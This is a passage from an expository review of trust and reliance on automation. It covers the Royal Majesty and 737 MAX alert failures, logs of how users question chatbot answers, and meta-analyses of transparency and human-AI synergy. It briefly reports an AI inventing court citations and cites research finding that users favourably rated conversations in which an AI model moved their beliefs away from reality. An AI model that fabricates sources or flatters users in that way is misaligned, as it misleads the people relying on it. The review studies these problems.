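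The officers had learned from experience to depend on this loud alarm. The receiver had often lost its signal for a few minutes, and the position alarm had usually sounded along with the chirp and letters. The NTSB suggests that the officers may also have learned to ignore the letters. The receiver gave the same one-second chirp whether it lost the signal for a few minutes or for a day. The NTSB recommended alarms that continue until someone silences them.

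The officers' general trust in the receiver was understandable, since it had worked well for over three years. But their trust lacked the temporal specificity that Lee and See describe, because when the receiver's ability fell, their trust still matched its long-run average performance. The fault report should have corrected their trust, but it was too faint.

Other checks could have saved the ship even without a louder report. A second receiver, which used radio signals from land, showed the correct position throughout the approach to Nantucket, but nobody properly compared it with the GPS. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar where he expected one, but it was the wrong buoy, and he didn't confirm which one it was. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He also took no action when lookouts reported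 unexpected red lights and then white water ahead.

The NTSB named four probable causes: the officers' over-reliance on the automation, the cruise line's failure to train them properly, flaws in the design of the bridge equipment and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. It also criticised international standards for training and equipment. The faint fault report was one of the design flaws, but the investigation can't show how much it contributed on its own.

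### The 737 MAX alert

The Boeing 737 MAX has a sensor on each side of its nose to measure the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift. An alert was supposed to appear when the two sensors' readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, but it could not work on more than 80% of the aircraft.

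The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* of 2020 traces the fault to a software repair. Under some conditions, the alert could appear when one sensor had no valid data, which made the comparison meaningless. In 2015, a supplier fixed this by allowing the alert to appear only if the display also had an angle-of-attack dial. But the dial was optional, and fewer than one aircraft in five had it. Boeing tested the repair and accepted it without noticing the side effect.

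Boeing discovered the mistake in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the aircraft. It decided that the missing alert didn't affect safety and postponed the correction until 2020. Staff prepared a notice for airlines, but Boeing never sent it. A year later, it gave the Indonesian airline Lion Air a manual that still described a working alert.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, found in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one during the take-off run. A stall warning began just after take-off, although the aircraft's speed and attitude looked normal. Then an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots had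 several warnings, but none pointed to the angle-of-attack sensors. The KNKT concluded that the lack of an alert about the sensors significantly reduced the pilots' awareness of the situation.

It is much less certain that the alert would have saved them. Boeing argued that it gave only supplementary information and called for no particular action. The alert also couldn't have shown which of the two sensors was wrong. Claims Journal (2019) reports that in the second 737 MAX crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, the pilots recognised the type of failure they faced but still couldn't control the aircraft.

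The alert might have been more useful a day earlier, because mechanics on the ground have time to test a sensor that a pilot struggling with the controls does not. The same sensor had been wrong by the same amount on the aircraft's previous flight, which landed safely. The House Transportation Committee counts the missing alert on that flight as one of three lost chances to find the faulty sensor before the fatal flight, because an alert could have led the crew, and then the mechanics, to investigate.

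Even so, people had not made good use of the reports they did get. Over the preceding days, pilots had repeatedly reported faults in the speed and altitude displays, and one crew continued a flight with failed instruments, against the airline's procedures. The cockpit recording from the fatal flight contains no discussion of the faults in the aircraft's maintenance log, so an alert the day before might have led to another log entry that nobody discussed.

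Investigators found many other causes. The manuals and training did not cover MCAS. The two pilots coordinated poorly, and the captain handed over control without explaining that he had been constantly correcting the aircraft's nose-down movement. An air traffic controller added to their workload by giving them eight heading changes. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), a summary of the findings, lists nine contributing factors.

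### A faint report and a missing one

An officer on the *Royal Majesty* could have found the fault at any time by walking to the chart room and looking closely. A louder alarm or a routine inspection would have been enough. A 737 MAX pilot could not have noticed the missing alert, however attentive, because nothing showed that it was missing.

The missing alert also made silence misleading. The KNKT points out that pilots trained on earlier 737s would have known about the alert but not that it couldn't appear. They could reasonably have taken its absence as evidence that the sensors agreed. The earlier example of a detector that catches 95% of faults shows how large this mistake can be. If faults affect 1% of tasks, a supervisor who hears no alarm faces about a 1 in 1,900 chance of a fault when the detector works and a 1 in 100 chance when it is broken. A supervisor who doesn't know it is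 broken therefore underestimates the chance of a fault by a factor of about 19.

The *Royal Majesty*'s officers made the same mistake with the position alarm. It worked but couldn't detect this fault, and they took the lack of an alarm as a sign that the satellite data were good. Supervisors therefore need to know which faults a detector can miss and whether it is working at all. The fault-report experiments described earlier mostly tested what people do after a message, so they provide little evidence about how people respond when no message appears.

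Accident reports cover only the cases where something went wrong. If an officer on another ship had heard a faint chirp and reconnected the cable, nobody would have investigated. Two accidents therefore can't show how often people miss weak signals, or how often they cope without an alert. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the warning signs look more obvious than they were at the time.

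Investigators can test some of their conclusions. After the Lion Air crash, the NTSB and Boeing installed a deliberately misaligned sensor on an aircraft and found that the standard installation test detected it. This is good evidence that the same test, done properly, would have caught the faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft. No such test can show what the pilots would have done if the alert had appeared.

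### How people question chatbots

AI systems have also caused accidents. In the US court case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers cited court decisions that an AI system had invented, and the court penalised the lawyers. Such cases, like the accidents above, become known because something went wrong. Logs of ordinary conversations also include uses that ended well, so they give a broader picture.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined what people wrote after 489,283 chatbot answers. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity had shared some of the conversations publicly, and the rest came from ChatGPT users who had agreed to have theirs collected. In about three quarters of cases, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model sorted these replies into "checking" (such as asking for a source), "challenging" (such as offering a correction)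 and "accepting" (carrying on without doing either).

Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers. The researchers didn't assess whether the answers were right, so that figure alone can't show whether users relied on the chatbots too much or too little.

The figure also misses some of the checking people did. Someone who looked up an answer elsewhere, found it correct and moved on counts as accepting it. The study leaves out answers nobody replied to, including those people used straight away and those that made them give up. People who share their conversations may not be typical users.

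The users often had little to check. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because the software that detected these appeals was right only about two thirds of the time in a small test, and exporting the conversations may have removed some sources. Correcting for the false matches still leaves appeals to authority about 16 times as common as web addresses.

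When a user asks the chatbot whether its answer is right, the reply comes from the same system that may have made the mistake. The hourly positions on the *Royal Majesty* had the same weakness, because they came from the receiver they were supposed to check. A link at least lets the user look at independent evidence.

Expressions of uncertainty made little difference to what users did next. After an answer with uncertain wording, the ratio of checks to acceptances was about 10% higher than after other answers, and the ratio of challenges to acceptances was about 4% higher. But in the laboratory, a phrase such as "I'm not sure" almost stopped people from relying on an answer. One likely reason for the difference is that chatbots hedge so often that users stop noticing. Uncertain wording appeared in 62% of Grok's answers. The software also used lists of phrases to detect uncertainty, so it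 would have counted a polite "perhaps" along with a serious warning.

These findings are only associations. Chatbots may hedge more on difficult questions, and people might question those answers more anyway. The pattern also varied by task. When people wanted technical help, they checked uncertain answers slightly more but challenged them less. In that setting, a hedge may lead people to ask for an explanation before they dispute the answer.

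Questioning was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned at least about 71% of answers. Such conversations were more common in technical help (14%) than in writing (5%), perhaps because users can tell immediately that an answer is bad when a program doesn't run.

A user who had questioned one answer was about 25 percentage points more likely to question the next. Most of this difference was between conversations, so it is weak evidence that finding a problem makes people more alert. Within the same conversation, estimates ranged from 3 points less likely to 8 points more likely, depending on the method. Some people may be more sceptical than others, or some chatbots may have given worse answers, but it isn't possible to tell these explanations apart from the logs.

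Users' satisfaction with a system doesn't show whether they were right to rely on it. Mitchell and colleagues describe research by Sharma and others, which found that users gave favourable ratings to real conversations with Claude in which their beliefs, values or actions moved further from reality.

Conversations with chatbots are also only a rough guide to how people supervise agents. A chatbot's user can question an answer before acting on it, but an agent may already have deleted a file or sent a payment by the time its user questions it. Mitchell and colleagues draw partly on programmers' accounts of approving one agent request after another, which one programmer found "stultifying". Such accounts show that the problem exists but not how common it is, since people who are content with the process have less reason to write about it.

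A more useful log would link each approval to its outcome. For example, it could record whether a programmer read an agent's change before accepting it and whether anyone later had to undo it. Researchers could use such a log to estimate over-reliance in ordinary work, but not under-reliance.

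## Reviews and meta-analyses

A meta-analysis pools many experiments and can detect effects too small for any one of them to establish. To combine different measures, researchers convert each result to standard deviations, using Hedges' g or the very similar Cohen's d. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. These labels can mislead because g depends on how much people's scores vary. A gain of 5 percentage points in accuracy gives a g of 1 if the standard deviation of the scores is 5 points, but 0.33 if it is 15.

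Most of the pooled results concern average trust or overall accuracy. Neither shows directly whether people relied on an agent in the right cases.

### What changes trust

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) pooled 164 comparisons from 30 studies. The factors had an average effect on trust of g = 0.48, which means that a typical person in the more trusting group trusts the automation more than about 68% of people in the other group do. Features of the automation (0.53) and of the people using it (0.49) had similar effects. Too few studies varied the environment to estimate its effect.

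The result shows that trust can be changed, but not that it becomes more accurate. The figure also averages over many kinds of factors, so it doesn't estimate the separate effects of forecasts, fault reports or explanations.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens found that making automation more reliable raised people's trust in it about twice as much as their reliance on it, according to a master's thesis, *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026).

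### Three reviews of transparency

Reviews of transparency mix explanations with success forecasts. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) used the most cautious method, comparing 17 experiments without pooling their numbers. It found that when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it, transparency tended to improve their performance and their awareness of the situation without adding to their workload. This finding doesn't extend to people who only monitored an agent, and the review didn't cover trust.

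Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, drew on 81 studies and reached the most favourable result. Short, whose thesis Wickens co-supervised, gives their average effects of adding or increasing transparency:

| | All tasks | Routine operation | When the automation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.81 | +0.72 | +1.12 |
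| Reliance | +0.45 | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

The last column is the closest these reviews come to measuring appropriate reliance, but it is hard to interpret. Reliance rose about four times as much when the automation failed as it did in routine operation, which looks like over-reliance, but people also made fewer errors. Both could be true if different experiments measured reliance and errors, or if some measured reliance over a whole session that included a failure. The reduction in errors was less than half as large during failures, when a supervisor most needs it. The overall effect on errors is so close to the effect in routine operation that little of the evidence probably comes from failures.

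The least favourable analysis is by Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, a talk based on a doctoral dissertation. Rajabiyazdi included only randomised experiments in which people faced uncertainty and had something to lose. Forty-six qualified, and 30 of them measured task performance. To compare similar displays, Rajabiyazdi separated experiments that disclosed one extra type of information from those that disclosed two or more. *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, a summary of the work, reports that one such analysis, of ten studies, did not justify concluding that transparency improves performance on average.

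### Why the reviews disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each review counted. Sargent and colleagues included confidence ratings, raw data and accounts of how a system works, and they combined studies that introduced transparency with studies that increased it. Their large sample makes the average more precise, but that average covers very different displays. The studies within each of Rajabiyazdi's groups were more alike, so the groups were much smaller.

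Small groups of experiments can easily miss a real benefit. Suppose the true effect of transparency averages 0.3 but varies between systems with a standard deviation of 0.5. Even if each of ten experiments measured its own effect perfectly, the 95% confidence interval for the average would extend about 0.36 either side of the estimate, so it would often include zero. Rajabiyazdi's failure to find a benefit is therefore not evidence that there is none.

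Even a reliable average may be a poor guide for designers. In the same example, the effect varies so much between systems that transparency would make performance worse in roughly a quarter of them. Rajabiyazdi recommends asking what would happen in a new system. The right figure for this is a prediction interval, which covers the likely effect in the next system, whereas a confidence interval covers only the average. In the example, the prediction interval would run from about −0.7 to 1.3 even if researchers knew the average exactly.

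The reviews also measured different outcomes. Rajabiyazdi had not yet pooled the 38 experiments that measured trust, so that analysis doesn't contradict Sargent and colleagues' finding that transparency raises trust. The results on performance do differ, but neither result settles the question. Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked the quality of the studies or tested for publication bias, which is journals' tendency to publish positive results more often. Many experiments had also reported too little data to include.

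Pooling experiments that use the same task is one way to reduce the variety. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, combined their own experiments on choosing uncrewed vehicles. With higher transparency, people used the automation more accurately, decided faster, had a lower workload and trusted the automation more. The two newest experiments had shown no gain in accuracy by themselves. The combined result is good evidence for this task, but accuracy may have improved mainly because people accepted more correct advice, as they did in the group's 2024 experiment.

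### Does trust follow reliability more closely?

Experiments that vary both transparency and reliability can suggest whether a display improves calibration, which a rise in average trust can't show. If the display helps people judge a system, it should widen the gap in trust between a reliable system and an unreliable one.

Short describes four published experiments of this kind, and their results conflict. In two, transparency didn't change how strongly trust depended on reliability. In a third, by Kaltenbach and Dolgov, transparency made trust depend more on reliability. In the fourth, by Gegoff and colleagues, low reliability reduced trust less when transparency was higher, so trust depended less on reliability. Short also mentions an unpublished experiment with a similar result.

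A narrower gap can be reasonable. A program that is right 65% of the time becomes more useful if its display lets people catch its errors, so they may have good reason to rate it higher. But these results give no general support to the idea that transparency makes trust follow reliability.

*When to Trust the Machine* (Hani, Margondai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 24 million decisions made by simulated people and found that high transparency reduced errors in trust calibration by 42.5%. The researchers programmed the simulated people to lose trust about three times as fast after an error as they gained it after a success, and this asymmetry then appears among the paper's findings. The results follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence about how real people respond to a display.

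### AI advice: better than people, worse than the best partner

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest analysis of people working with AI. It covers 370 effects from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), although signs of publication bias suggest that this figure may be too high. But they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). Vaccaro and colleagues call a positive result on this second comparison "synergy". On average, a supervisor who only wanted accuracy would have done better to give the whole task to whichever was better alone.

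Human-AI combinations outperformed both the person and the AI alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

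| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People would also have scored 69% on the hotel reviews if they had followed the AI on a random 78% of them and their own judgement on the rest, so that score is no evidence that they knew when the AI was right. With the birds, people could not have scored above 81% by choosing at random between the AI's answers and their own, so they must have chosen well. Synergy is therefore good evidence of resolution. A lack of synergy is weaker evidence against resolution, because people with some sense of when the AI is right can still score below a very accurate AI by rejecting too much of its advice.

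Results also varied widely between experiments. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the variation that Vaccaro and colleagues report implies that 95% of them lie between about −2.4 and 1.9. The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor predictor of the effect for any particular combination of person, AI and task.

### Explanations and confidence displays in the pooled data

Vaccaro and colleagues also compared results with and without explanations, and with and without a display of the AI's confidence. The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals:

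| | Shown | Not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations: team compared with the better partner | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |
| Explanations: team compared with people alone | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) |
| Confidence: team compared with the better partner | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) |
| Confidence: team compared with people alone | 0.59 (0.47 to 0.71) | 0.66 (0.52 to 0.81) |

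None of the differences between the two columns was statistically significant. Explanations made almost no difference to either comparison. Confidence displays were associated with a smaller loss relative to the better partner, but also with a slightly smaller gain over people alone, so there is no consistent sign of a benefit.

The evidence does not fully support Vaccaro and colleagues' suggestion that researchers should give explanations and confidence displays less attention. A rough calculation that treats the groups as independent puts the effect of confidence displays on synergy between −0.1 and 0.45, so a useful gain remains possible. Most of the contrast is between experiments, so the groups also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Explanations could also help in some tasks and harm in others, as the maze and law-school experiments suggest, and still have an average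 effect near zero.

Software can also use a forecast without showing it to anyone. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work between person and AI in advance. In one, by Hemmer and colleagues, an AI predicted how confident a person would be about each image, classified the images on which it was more confident, and left the rest to the person. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. The average effect across the three experiments was g = 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

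These data also come from conditions very different from supervising agents. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, coded the design of every experiment. All 370 effects came from artificial settings in which people had only one task. Only two came from designs in which the system acted on its own solution unless the person vetoed it. The experiments also predate current AI agents.

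### Explanations with and without feedback

Berger and colleagues coded the experiments to test an objection to the discouraging average result, which is that people can't learn when to trust an AI if they never find out whether it was right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions that gave people this feedback during the main task. Participants typically completed 30 trials in a single session, without practice.

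Berger and colleagues reanalysed the data and estimated synergy separately for each combination of feedback and explanations. Here the brackets hold 95% credible intervals, the ranges that contain the true average with 95% probability under their model:

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| AI explained its answers | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
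| No explanations | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) |

The clearest contrast is in the middle row, where the AI explained its answers and synergy was 0.60 higher with feedback than without it. The data were 21 times as likely under models in which feedback mattered as under models in which it didn't. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn from the results how reliable the AI is.

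This fits the theory that explanations work by teaching people about an agent, but the evidence that explanations themselves have an effect is weaker than the contrast suggests. That effect is the difference between estimates in the same column, rather than the same row. With feedback, the estimates are 0.30 with explanations and −0.02 without, and their intervals overlap widely.

No experiment in the collection varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. The preprint lists only five papers that combined feedback with explanations. One is Bansal, Wu and colleagues' study of reviews and law-school questions, in which people achieved synergy when shown only confidence figures. People and the AI were about equally good at the study's tasks, which makes synergy easier to achieve. At least some of the positive estimate may therefore reflect the choice of tasks.

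To check for such confounding, Berger and colleagues added each of Vaccaro and colleagues' other factors to the analysis in turn, and the direction of the results stayed the same. But knowing which partner was better doesn't show by how much. Vaccaro and colleagues also list 142 effects with explanations, while the reanalysis has 172. The exact estimates are tentative until someone explains this difference.

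The published version, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), has the same estimates but a more careful title and conclusion. It calls for experiments that vary opportunities to learn. It also looks at three studies with data on individual trials, in which participants learned to side with an AI that outperformed them, but only when they had informative signals.

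Averages over whole sessions may hide such learning, so the benefit of feedback could be larger than estimated. A direct test would randomly assign people to receive feedback, explanations, both or neither, then compare their decisions on later cases with neither provided.
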